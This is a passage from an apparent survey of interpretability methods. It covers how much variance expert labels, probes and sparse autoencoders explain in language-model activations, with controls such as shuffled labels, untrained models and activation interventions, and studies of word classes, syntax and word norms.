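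Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten models lay along the *first principal component*, the single direction in which activations vary most. They call the remaining variance *content variance*. An SAE for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the content variance.

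If the first principal component holds a fraction $w_1$ of the variance, any explained share splits into two parts:

$$\text{total share} = w_1 \times (\text{share along it}) + (1 - w_1) \times (\text{share of content variance})$$

The dominant direction inflates an SAE's score because the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly. It deflates the scores of expert labels, such as those for grammar or moral concern, because they will usually explain little of it. In the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the first component holds 93% of the variance at layer 12 but only 11% at the final layer. Labels that explained none of the first component and 20% of the remaining variance at both layers would score 1.4% at layer 12 and 17.8% at the final layer. This increase would come entirely from the first component's smaller share of the variance, but a reader might well conclude that the model computes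 the labels in its last layers.

Leaving out the first token of each text sometimes fixes this. In GPT-2, it cuts the first component's share of the variance from 96.7% to 3.9%, so with that token included, a label that meant only "this is the first token" would probably explain nearly all the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, the share falls from 96.6% to 2.9%. But in Qwen-2.5-7B, it only falls from 99.9% to 99.7%, because the massive activations also occur at other positions. Removing the tokens with the largest activations can work in such cases. Delisle and Tan removed the top 0.8% at one middle layer of a related model, Qwen3-8B, and the share fell from 99.1% to 2.5%. Researchers can also keep every token, subtract the first component and report the share of content variance separately. With either approach, a figure for variance explained means little unless the researcher states which tokens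 and directions it includes.

### Rival definitions of "explained variance"

Researchers also compute different quantities under the same name. To see how far apart they can be, take six tokens whose activations have two entries: (10, 10), (−10, 10), (0, 11), (0, 9), (0, 11) and (0, 9). Their average is (0, 10). A probe predicts (8, 10) and (−8, 10) for the first two and the average for the other four. Here is what four definitions make of the same predictions:

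| Definition | Calculation | Explained |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | add up all squared errors, divide by all squared distances from the average | 94% |
| Average over dimensions | compute the share for each entry, then average the two | 48% |
| Average over tokens | compute the share for each token, then average the six | 32% |
| Uncentred | as pooled, but divide by the squared length of the activations | 98.5% |

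The pooled version is standard, and the UV formula above uses it. It gives large dimensions more weight, which is why massive activations distort it.

Averaging R² over dimensions gives a dimension that barely varies the same weight as one that varies a lot. In the example, the probe explains 96% of the variance in the first entry and none in the second. Scikit-learn's widely used *sklearn.metrics.r2_score* averages this way by default, so it is easy to report this version by accident. The function can also weight dimensions by their variance, which gives the pooled figure. Equal weighting does reduce the influence of massive activations, but rotating the axes that describe the activation changes the result.

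Averaging relative error over tokens gives the most influence to tokens whose activations are close to the average, because even a small error is relatively large there. Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, found this calculation in the code of two widely used SAE tools. He also corrected his own figures after using a non-standard definition, and one fell from 80% to 72% even though the predictions hadn't changed.

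The uncentred version gives credit for predicting the average activation. If the squared length of the average activation equals the total variance, predicting that average for every token scores 50% without any labels. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) reports using this measure for its SAEs. It also excludes tokens whose squared length is more than 20 times the median. Excluding them changed the result by less than 3 percentage points for every model except Qwen3-8B, where they accounted for most of the error.

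Each of these four measures suits some purpose, but their values are not comparable. A set of labels that scores 48% on one may be better than a set that scores 94% on another.

### What the best possible labels could explain

Even with one agreed definition, it is hard to say whether 5% is a lot, partly because a short list of labels cannot explain very much, however well experts choose it.

In the encoding probe, every prediction is the constant $b$ plus some mixture of the lists $w_1, \dots, w_k$. All the predictions therefore lie in a flat slice of the activation space with at most $k$ dimensions. Principal component analysis finds the slice of that size that comes closest to the data, because, as Barez and colleagues explain, it picks the perpendicular directions that maximise explained variance. So on the same tokens,

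$$\text{share explained by } k \text{ labels} \;\le\; \text{share explained by the top } k \text{ principal components}$$

The nine DSM-5 symptoms can't explain more of the activations than the top nine components do, and the 26 CATO factors can't explain more than the top 26. If every token gets exactly one of $K$ categories, the limit is $K-1$ components, since a token that isn't in any of the first $K-1$ categories must be in the last. The limit applies to labels entered additively. A researcher can add a column for a combination of labels, such as "noun and first word of the sentence", but each added column counts as one more label.

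This ceiling is hard to reach because the method fits the components to the activations and gives each token an exact number for each component, whereas an expert label usually gives only a yes or no based on the text. The components can also mix any number of concepts, so reaching the ceiling would not make them a good vocabulary.

Delisle and Tan's measurements show where the ceiling lies for 64 components. The table gives the share of content variance explained in the middle layer of five models, along with two more flexible methods that use 64 numbers per token:

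| Model | Top 64 components | 64 components chosen for each token | SAE with 64 active features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46% | 64% | 86% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 26% | 36% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 41% | 75% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 41% | 53% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 48% | 56% | 79% |

In Llama-3.1-8B, 64 additive labels could explain at most about 31% of the content variance, even if someone designed them only for that purpose.

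The SAE gets past this limit because it can use a different set of 64 directions for each token, chosen from a dictionary that has 16,384 entries for Llama-3.1-8B. The right size-matched comparison therefore depends on the label set. A short list such as CATO should be compared with the same number of components. A long vocabulary from which only a few labels apply to each token, such as word identities or word senses, should be compared with an SAE that has a similar number of features in total and a similar number active at once.

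An SAE is a looser benchmark than the principal components because it is only the best solution that one training run found. For example, when Delisle and Tan removed the first principal component before training, the figure for Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 68% to 79%. *SAEBench*, a benchmark with over 200 SAEs, finds that gains on proxy measures like this one do not reliably improve practical performance.

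A scheme that gives each token exactly one of $K$ labels sorts the tokens into $K$ groups, so it cannot explain more variance than the best possible sorting into $K$ groups. K-means clustering searches for that sorting by minimizing the variance within groups. Heimersheim tried this on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model and found that 4,096 to 16,384 clusters explained 72% to 87% of the variance, depending on the layer and the number of clusters. Because this is total variance, a dominant direction may account for some of it. He describes the work as a weekend experiment, but it suggests that when a scheme has thousands of categories, a high share of explained variance may reflect little more than the number of categories.

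A ceiling also helps to divide up the variance that the labels miss. Suppose 26 legal factors explain 3% of the content variance on held-out text, shuffled factors explain none, and the top 26 components explain 20%, which is the ceiling. The factors then capture 15% of what the best 26 additive labels could. A different list of 26 labels could explain up to 17 percentage points more. Explaining the other 80 points would take a longer list, or labels that combine non-additively.

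## Checking that a match is real and that the model uses it

A decoding probe with 97% accuracy, or a label that explains 5% of the variance, shows that labels and activations match statistically. But the probe may have learned the task itself, the activations may encode another property that correlates with the label, or the match may be a coincidence found by searching thousands of features. Even if the match is real, the model may not use the information.

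### Control tasks

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can memorise which words get which label. To measure this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second job, a *control task*. They drew one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random for every word in the vocabulary and kept that tag wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

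| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with 1,000 hidden units beats the linear probe by only 0.1 points on the real tags but by over 21 on the random ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because word identity is easier to read from the first.

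*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises the random tags for not resembling language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but a control task always gives it the same tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that looked like the least selective of those tested, although a different test had suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that activations contain word identity, so success on random tags does not come from the probe alone. Selectivity is therefore safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for measuring how much grammar the activations contain.

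A good control preserves whatever shortcut the probe might take, whether that is word identity or something else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will work when copied into another run. Early activations worked more often than late ones, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore shuffles the real labels only among activations at the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.28 AUC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used more than position.

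Encoding probes need the same care. Suppose a text uses 100 equally common words, and someone sorts them at random into ten classes of ten. On average, these meaningless classes explain (10 − 1)/(100 − 1), or about 9%, of the variance between words. Testing on new tokens doesn't help, because the same words occur there too. Labels shuffled token by token explain almost nothing, so comparing against them would make the 9% look meaningful. The researcher should instead compare against random labels assigned word by word, or test the probe on words absent from the training data.

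### Correlated properties

Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But a selective probe can still detect a different property that correlates with the label, such as word identity when the label is part of speech.

The obvious remedy is to train a second probe on word identity alone and subtract its score. This fails when the word and the activation contain different parts of the answer. Imagine an activation that records the part of speech only when a word is used in an unusual way, as with "google" used as a verb. It would score worse than word identity, although it contains exactly what the context adds. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, give both probes the word:

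$$\text{gain} = \text{score}(\text{word and activation}) - \text{score}(\text{word alone})$$

In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, simple subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word itself fades, while the information added by context persists into much later layers. For names and sentiment, conditioning on the word did not change the pattern across layers. Conditional probing is the counterpart of leaving one group of labels out of an encoding probe.

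For whole passages, the usual baseline is a bag-of-words classifier, which uses word counts but not word order, as in a legal study described later. Names can be a confound too. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) asked whether activations in Mistral-7B arrange 169 demographic groups, such as Asian Hindus or Democrats aged 18 to 29, in the same way as the groups' survey answers do. For each pair of groups, Robbani measured the distance between their answers to Pew surveys and the distance between the activations for prompts naming them, then correlated the two sets of distances.

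The similarity of the groups' names alone correlated with the survey distances at 0.21 to 0.64. With name similarity controlled for, the correlations for one attention head (one of the parallel parts of an attention layer) were still 0.35 to 0.59 for five of the six pairs of attributes. For race combined with religion, the correlation was 0.23 and not quite significant. This kind of check can only remove confounds that researchers have thought of.

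### Chance matches among thousands of features

The SAE that Enkhbayar (2025) examined in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* has 32,768 features. If none of them were related to a label, about 328 would still pass a significance test at the 1% level. With 200 labelled examples, the best-matching feature would have a correlation of around 0.3 with the label, assuming the features' activations are independent and normally distributed.

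The simplest protection is to choose the feature on one part of the data and score it on another. Robbani did this with attention heads. For age combined with party, the best of 1,024 heads had a correlation of 0.74 with the survey distances, which fell to about 0.6 on held-out data. Robbani also repeatedly shuffled the groups and searched for the best head again. In one shuffle out of twenty, the best head's correlation reached at least 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. The best heads on the real data all exceeded these thresholds. However, a correlation of 0.4 is much weaker evidence when it comes from the best of a thousand heads than when it comes from a single head chosen in advance.

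Repeating the search after each shuffle is essential. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026), a study of machine learning on repeated measurements, tested eight candidate models on simulated data with no real effect. Shuffling only after choosing the best model gave a false positive 24% of the time, compared with 4% when the search was repeated after each shuffle.

Enkhbayar used *knockoffs*, which are artificial decoy features. Each decoy has the same correlations with the other features as its original, but adds no information about the label. A classifier receives the originals and decoys together, and each original's score is the size of its weight minus the size of its decoy's weight. Features unrelated to the label should have positive scores about as often as negative ones, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many large positive scores are due to chance.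 The method selects features that score above a threshold, which it sets to keep the expected share of false discoveries below a chosen level, here 10%.

Of the 512 most active features, 129 passed the test for film-review sentiment. The method limits false discoveries but not missed ones, so this result doesn't support Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations. The limit on false discoveries depends on decoys that imitate the features well. Enkhbayar drew the decoys from a bell-shaped distribution, but SAE features are zero on most tokens, so their distribution usually looks nothing like that.

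A match may also depend on one particular SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. For one part of Llama 3 8B, 30% of about 131,000 features were shared across the SAEs. It is therefore worth checking whether a feature that seems to represent "authority" in one SAE also appears in a retrained one.

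Large dictionaries can do well on the usual tests even if training has barely shaped them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of SAEs at or near random values and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.69 at predicting labels from a few features, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs, and 0.87 on how well descriptions of the features fitted, compared with 0.90. One baseline still leaves room for learning, because each direction can move until its cosine similarity with its starting direction is 0.8, which allows a similarity of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to the start. A search for expert labels should still include such a baseline, because a match that a near-random dictionary also produces is poor evidence that the SAE has found the model's own features.

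### The untrained-model control

Another check is to repeat the whole analysis on a model with random weights. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can all produce plausible explanations of such networks.

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention and MLP parts of Pythia-70m, a small language model. The SAEs explained 80–90% of the variance in nearly every part. SAEs for an untrained version of the same model explained about as much.

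This happens because text itself is regular. An untrained model gives each token a random list of numbers, but the list is the same every time the token appears, so an SAE can learn the lists for common tokens. Solinsky and Pakhomov estimate that an SAE with 32 active features could explain only about 6% of pure noise in 512 dimensions. That estimate is too low because it assumes the SAE keeps 32 fixed entries. Keeping the 32 largest would capture about a third of the variance. Both figures are far below 80%, so the untrained model's activations clearly have structure that the model didn't learn.

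Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found the same problem with descriptions of features. They compared trained Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with copies whose weights they had randomised. A language model's descriptions of the SAE features often fitted about equally well for the trained and randomised models, particularly the larger ones. But the randomised models' features tended to respond to only one or a few tokens and, unlike the trained models' features, did not become more varied in later layers.

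Part-of-speech labels will probably explain some variance even in an untrained model, because nouns and verbs are mostly different words. That measurement is correct, since the untrained model does contain this information, but only the difference between the trained and untrained models can count as evidence of what training added.

### Testing use by changing the activations

To find out whether a model uses a direction, researchers change the activation along it and watch what the model does. Let $v$ be the direction, scaled to length one, and $h$ the activation:

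- **Erasing** removes the direction: $h - (v \cdot h)\,v$
- **Steering** adds a chosen amount $c$ of it: $h + c\,v$
- **Swapping** gives it the value it has in another input, with activation $h'$: $h + (v \cdot h' - v \cdot h)\,v$

If $h = (3, 4)$ and $v = (1, 0)$, erasing the component along $v$ gives $(0, 4)$, and steering by 2 gives $(5, 4)$. If the other input's activation is $(-1, 7)$, swapping in its component along $v$ gives $(-1, 4)$. Researchers also swap whole activations, which tests everything at that token and layer at once.

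| Test | If behaviour changes as predicted | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing | The behaviour depends on something along this direction, though perhaps not on the labelled concept | The model may have a second copy, store the concept in another form, or not need it for these inputs |
| Steering | Later layers respond to the direction, but the model may not normally use it this way | The push may be too weak, or at the wrong layer or token |
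| Swapping | The difference between these two inputs along this direction contributes to the difference in behaviour | The difference may take another route, or the two inputs may produce similar behaviour anyway |

Swapping is usually the most informative of the three because it inserts a value that the model itself produces. Solinsky and Pakhomov used it to show that certain plural features affect the choice between verbs such as "is" and "are".

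Steering also gave a misleading result in their study. Adding one feature in a late layer strongly and consistently pushed the model towards plural verbs. But in sentences such as "The dogs that the woman sees…", the feature's normal strength followed the number of the embedded noun ("woman"), not the subject ("dogs"). The model could respond to the feature but wasn't using it to make the verb agree with the subject. Solinsky and Pakhomov now check how strong a feature normally is in each kind of sentence before they assign it a role.

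The effect of erasing a feature needs to be compared with the effect of erasing random directions, because almost any change may disturb a model. In the same study, 11.0% of the SAE features for one attention head, when erased, at least halved a link between two number features. Erasing random directions did so 11.6% of the time, and the researchers dropped that part of the analysis. They also found pairs of features that behaved almost identically, so erasing only one of a pair might have little effect even if the model relies on what both represent.

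The features that best match a label are not always the best for steering. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) takes the 100 SAE features with the highest statistical scores and replaces the lower half with random picks from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the new sets steered better than the original 100. But a few would probably do so by chance, so a fair test would choose the best set on one group of prompts and score it on another.

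Robbani's results show that a model can represent information it barely uses. A probe on the attention head mentioned above came 21–31% closer to the real survey answers than the model's own answers did. Yet replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predictions by less than 2% of their error. Swapping activations at any single layer had no significant effect for the attributes with the best internal arrangement, and the clearest effect was for one of the worst-arranged pairs. Since even a complete change of identity hardly affects the answers, a swap at one layer would be expected to show little. These null results show only that the model barely uses the information for these survey questions, and it might use the same information when writing a story.

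### Equally well computed, unequal shares of variance

The share of variance a feature explains doesn't show how much the model uses it either. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained small networks on tasks where they knew exactly what the network had to compute. One network received 32 binary inputs and had to report the value of one input (the easy feature) and whether the sum of four others was odd (the hard feature). It reported both perfectly on new data. The researchers then fitted an encoding probe for each feature. According to *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up for neuroscientists, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer just before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%.

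The next layer can make up for such a gap by using larger weights. If one feature separates its two classes by 10 units and the next layer gives it a weight of 1, the effect on the output is 10. A feature that separates its classes by 1 unit has only a hundredth of the variance, but with a weight of 10 it has the same effect.

Lampinen and colleagues found several things that change a feature's share without changing how well the network computes it:

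- **Learning order.** Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed the gap.
- **Complexity.** A network can compute a hard feature from different intermediate steps, which one label does not capture. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also gave every combination of the four inputs its own label, the gap disappeared.
- **Prevalence.** Features present in 10% of examples explained less than equally difficult ones present in 50%, as the prevalence formula would lead one to expect.
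- **Position.** In transformers that reported several features one after another, those reported earlier generally took up more variance near the output.

Complexity matters for expert schemes because a clinical or legal category often depends on several cues together. Its label may therefore explain little even if the model represents each cue strongly. These biases have no simple correction because they vary with the network's design. In one experiment, image networks of a common type represented shape most strongly, although colour was easier to learn.

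The network made full use of the hard feature, despite its low variance. Steering along that feature's direction flipped the network's answers about it without affecting answers about the easy feature, unless the push was extremely large. Flipping the hard feature took a smaller push than flipping the easy one, because its two classes were closer together. But when the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly and did no better than chance on the hard one.

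Raunak, Gupta and colleagues had found a similar result for word embeddings in *On Dimensional Linguistic Properties of the Word Embedding Space* (2019). In one set of 300-dimensional embeddings, the top 100 principal components accounted for 75% of the variance and the bottom 100 for 9%. Classifiers predicted the depth of a sentence's syntactic tree with 50.7% accuracy from the top components and 56.8% from the bottom ones.

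SAEs have this problem too, because they are trained to reduce squared error, and most of that error comes from features with high variance. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of SAE they tested explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them common.

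The 2025 follow-up adds the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Someone without the key could see every intermediate number and still find no pattern that resembles the quantities involved. Nothing suggests that language models work like this, but the example shows that a system can compute something without representing it in a form that a regression would find.

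A concept that explains little of the variance may therefore still be important. Explaining a large share doesn't show that the model uses a concept either, since SAEs explain most of the variance even in an untrained Pythia model. The unexplained variance may also matter. In Lampinen and colleagues' network, a vocabulary that contained only the easy feature would explain over half of the variance but miss one of the network's two tasks entirely.

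## Linguistics: word classes, syntax and word norms

Most categories that linguists use apply to every sentence, so researchers can measure fairly directly how much these categories explain. Houghton and colleagues did this by dividing the variance of individual tokens into parts due to the word, its class, the combination of the two, and the context.

### Dividing a token into word, class and context

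The method needs words that occur in two classes, such as "walk", which can be a noun or a verb. Houghton and colleagues average the activations of each word in each class, then write every average as a sum of four parts:

$$M(i,c) = \mu + \alpha_i + \beta_c + \gamma_{ic}$$

The grand mean $\mu$ is the average over all words and classes. The item part $\alpha_i$ is what word $i$ adds in either class, and the class part $\beta_c$ is what class $c$ adds to any word. The *interaction* $\gamma_{ic}$ is what remains after subtracting these three, such as an effect specific to "walk" as a verb.

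Suppose, with invented numbers, that one entry of the activation averages 6 for "walk" as a noun and 10 for "walk" as a verb, and 1 for "run" as a noun and 3 for "run" as a verb. The grand mean is 5. "Walk" averages 8, so its item part is 3. Verbs average 6.5, so the class part for verbs is 1.5. The grand mean and these two parts add up to 9.5, but "walk" as a verb averages 10, so its interaction is 0.5. If the entry is 12 in one particular sentence, the context contributes the remaining 2.

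Each average comes from only a dozen or two sentences, and the resulting noise could be mistaken for an interaction. Houghton and colleagues therefore split the sentences into two halves and estimate each part once from each half. If the true interaction is $\gamma$, the two estimates are $\gamma + e_1$ and $\gamma + e_2$. Their product is $\gamma^2$ plus terms that average to zero, because the two errors are independent. Squaring a single estimate would add an error term $e_1^2$ that never averages out. In simulations with an interaction of 10%, the median estimate was 10.1%. When there was no interaction, the method falsely detected one about 5% of the time, which is the expected rate.

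The real text comes from six English Universal Dependencies collections. It supplies the 78 noun–verb words mentioned earlier and, by the same rule, 49 nouns that occur both as subjects and as objects. The six models have between 125 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Three are Pythia models, and three are BabyLM models trained on a much smaller amount of text of the kind available to children. Houghton and colleagues first divided each dimension by its standard deviation so that a few very large dimensions would not dominate. These are the shares of token variance at the last layer for nouns and verbs:

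| Model | Item | Class | Interaction | Context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM 125M | 36.3% | 3.1% | 4.2% | 56.4% |
| BabyLM 350M | 31.2% | 2.5% | 4.7% | 61.6% |
| BabyLM 1.3B | 25.8% | 1.5% | 3.2% | 69.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 22.4% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 67.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 20.3% | 3.0% | 7.6% | 69.1% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 18.8% | 2.4% | 6.8% | 72.0% |

The results for subjects and objects are similar, except that the interaction is smaller (2–3%). Across both contrasts, the item accounts for 19–38% of the variance, class for 1–3%, the interaction for 2–8% and context for 56–72%.

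Only the class column measures an expert category. Its share is low partly because the label makes a single two-way distinction, which can explain variation along only one direction out of 768 to 2,048. Rarity, which would lower the share for a symptom of depression, is not a cause here, because a typical word in the set occurs about equally often as a noun and as a verb.

Together, the 17 word classes and dozens of grammatical relations in Universal Dependencies would explain more than 1–3% of a language model's activations, so that figure doesn't measure how much grammar explains overall. Labelling all words, not just the ambiguous ones, would also raise the figure, but much of the increase would come from the overlap between word class and word identity. Houghton and colleagues exclude this overlap by comparing uses of the same word.

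In both families, the item share falls and the context share rises as the models get larger. Six small models are too few to show whether this continues in today's much larger ones. If it does, labels that depend only on the word will explain even less of what those models represent.

The share of variance due to word class also depends on where it is measured. Excluding context, class accounts for 4.9% of the remaining variance at the last layer of BabyLM 1.3B, but 12.3% after the final step that turns the activation into scores for the next token. In Pythia 1.4B, the share rises from 8.4% to 13.5%. The final step gives the noun–verb difference more weight than its size in the activation suggests, which is another reason not to equate a small share of variance with a small role. For subjects and objects, the share does not consistently increase.

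### Class information outside the class direction

The interaction also contains information about class. Houghton and colleagues removed the noun–verb direction that all the words share, then trained a separate probe for each word to tell its noun uses from its verb uses. The probes averaged 94% accuracy in Pythia 1.4B and 90% in BabyLM 1.3B. Probes that told subjects from objects reached 84% and 80%, respectively. With shuffled labels, accuracy was about 50% in every case.

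Subtracting a class direction therefore doesn't remove the class. A researcher who predicts activations from the labels "noun" and "verb" will still find the distinction in the part the labels don't predict, in a form that differs from word to word.

It is less clear that this word-specific information is grammatical. The noun "book" means something to read, while the verb usually means to reserve, so a probe could separate the two by meaning alone. The preceding words also differ, because nouns often follow "the" and verbs often follow "to". To test the effect of the preceding word, Houghton and colleagues predicted the interaction from that word's activation, which explained only 8–21% of it at the last layer. A more flexible predictor hardly changed the result.

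Some of the interaction may also come from how neural networks compute rather than from English. In a separate experiment, Houghton and colleagues trained small networks on artificial languages, some of which had no interaction between word and class. Networks with a standard non-linear layer still developed a detectable interaction in 45% of these cases, although it was usually very small. Purely linear networks cannot develop one because they only add up the contributions of their inputs.

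### Syntax beyond word embeddings

Shen and colleagues used their encoding probe on BERT to ask a related question, whether syntactic labels explain anything that word embeddings don't. They used about 180,000 tokens from audiobook transcripts. Their syntactic features were part of speech, grammatical relation, the depth of the sentence's syntax tree, the token's depth in that tree, word position and sentence length. The embeddings came from fastText, which gives each word the same list of numbers in every sentence.

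Leaving out either group raised the unexplained variance, and leaving out the word embeddings raised it more at every layer. The curves for RoBERTa and ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, looked much the same. Shen and colleagues interpret only the gaps between the curves with and without a group, not the absolute values, which also reflect everything missing from their list of features.

The gap for syntax probably includes some things that are not syntax. BERT adds a list of numbers for each position to its starting activations, so word position could explain some variance even if the model knew no grammar. The fastText embeddings are also an imperfect stand-in for word identity. A linear classifier could predict the part of speech from them only 63% of the time, although choosing each word's most common tag gets about 90% right in English. Part-of-speech labels can therefore supply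 facts about individual words that the embeddings leave out. Houghton and colleagues avoid this second problem by holding the word constant, and they still find a class effect. It therefore seems safe to conclude that models represent some syntax beyond word identity, but it is harder to say how much.

### Matching SAE features to linguistic phenomena

*LinguaLens* (Jing, Yao and colleagues, 2025) covered far more of linguistics than parts of speech and grammatical relations. It searched Llama-3.1-8B for SAE features that match 145 phenomena from linguistics textbooks, 99 in English and 46 in Chinese. These range from morphology (the forms of words) and syntax to semantics (meaning) and pragmatics (how people use language in context, for example to be polite).

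For each phenomenon, they collected 50 sentences that contain it and made a minimal edit to remove it from each. For the verb "be" used to link a subject to a description, one pair is "My grandmother was a nurse" and "My grandmother worked as a nurse". They then scored every SAE feature on two questions:

- When the feature is off in the edited sentence, how often is it on in the original?
- When it is on in the original, how often is it off in the edited sentence?

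The match score is the harmonic mean of the two answers, so it is high only if both are high. GPT-4o examined the ten best candidates and kept those whose activity seemed to fit the phenomenon.

Jing and colleagues also tested whether the features affect what the model writes, using five phenomena. They set a feature's strength to 10 or to 0, and GPT-4o judged whether the phenomenon had become more or less prominent in the text. The table gives the success rates, with the rates for randomly chosen features in brackets:

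| Level | Match score, English / Chinese | Phenomenon tested | Strengthening | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.75 / 0.64 | past tense | 12% (4%) | 48% (44%) |
| Syntax | 0.82 / 0.86 | linking verbs | 52% (24%) | 48% (40%) |
| Semantics | 0.78 / 0.74 | causality | 32% (20%) | 40% (36%) |
| Semantics | 0.78 / 0.74 | simile | 72% (52%) | 48% (52%) |
| Pragmatics | 0.79 / 0.70 | politeness | 60% (32%) | 44% (20%) |

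The match scores are probably somewhat too high, because Jing and colleagues selected the features and scored them on the same 50 pairs. The English scores are also too close together to show that the model represents one level better than another. A high score does not guarantee a real match either. Three linguists reviewed 290 candidates and rejected 169. They agreed with GPT-4o on 279 of the 290 (kappa = 0.92), so GPT-4o seems to be a good filter for this purpose.

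The best evidence that features match specific phenomena comes from testing them on similar-looking ones. A past-tense feature was active in 80 out of 80 past-tense sentences and in none of the sentences with endings such as "-ing" or "-er". A feature for intransitive verbs, which take no object, was active in 74 out of 80 sentences with such verbs and in none with transitive, linking or modal verbs.

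The interventions are less convincing. With 50 trials per condition, chance could easily explain most of the smaller gaps. Strengthening a feature had a clear effect for linking verbs and politeness, and probably for simile, but removing one had a clear effect only for politeness. Jing and colleagues suggest that other features make up for the one removed, but changing up to four related features at once barely increased the effect compared with random features. Strengthening the past-tense feature also made the text incoherent. With only one or two phenomena per level, the table doesn't show that pragmatic features influence the output more than morphological ones.

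### Word norms by layer

Psychologists who study language have built another kind of scheme, called *norms*, which give each word a number. Some norms are average ratings, for example of how pleasant or concrete a word is. Others record how quickly people recognise the word or how often it occurs. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) used linear probes to predict 58 norms from each layer of ten models with up to 32 billion parameters. Five of the models were BERT-type models, which read text in both directions, and the other five read it from left to right.

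Word frequency was easiest to predict from relatively early layers, and norms such as pleasantness and concreteness from later ones. The order was similar across models, with correlations above 0.3 for every pair of models and above 0.7 for some pairs of the same type. This roughly fits the stages that Jing and colleagues describe in Llama, from word forms and basic syntax in layers 0–2 to figures of speech in layers 17–31. But neither study found a strict sequence. Metaphor is prominent in both the second and the last of Llama's four stages, and when words appeared in sentences, the probes for norms kept 80–90% of their best performance across much of the network.

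How a researcher obtains a word's activation matters about as much as the choice of model. Tikhomirova and Wulff compared activations for words on their own, for words in a fixed question about their meaning, and averaged over 50 natural sentences. Putting words in sentences improved the median score by 0.11 and changed which layers seemed best.

The score is the $R^2$ on the real norms minus the $R^2$ on shuffled ones. Because the shuffled values were negative, as low as −0.58, subtracting them raises the score. A probe with an $R^2$ of 0.3 on the real norms and −0.2 on shuffled ones scores 0.5, so a layer can look better just because its probe does worse on random data. The choice of measure affects the conclusion for BERT-type models, where the last fifth of the layers contained 7% of the best layers by this score but 30% by plain $R^2$. In left-to-right models, the last fifth contained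 less than 1% of the best layers on both measures, which is good evidence that their last layers are a poor place to look for word norms.

These probes show what can be decoded but don't measure how much variance the norms explain. The earlier decomposition gives an upper limit. A norm has the same value wherever the word occurs, so it can explain only differences between words. In the models that Houghton and colleagues studied, the item part held 19–38% of the variance, so even a complete set of norms could explain no more than that.

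### When grammatical features appear in training

All the measurements so far come from finished models. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) follows features through training by comparing *checkpoints*, copies of a model saved at different stages. It uses a *crosscoder*, an SAE that learns one set of features for several checkpoints, with a different direction for each feature at each checkpoint. Separate SAEs would learn separate sets of features, which would be hard to match up.

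They focused on subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" and not "is" after "the dogs". Pythia-1B was close to guessing after 128 million tokens of training and over 90% correct after 4 billion, with little change up to the end at 286 billion. For each feature, they estimated how much removing it would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint, then expressed the three effects as shares of their sum. If the effects were 2, 1 and 1, the shares would be 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. These are some of the features for the middle layer:

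| What the feature responds to | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| the word piece "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| the singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

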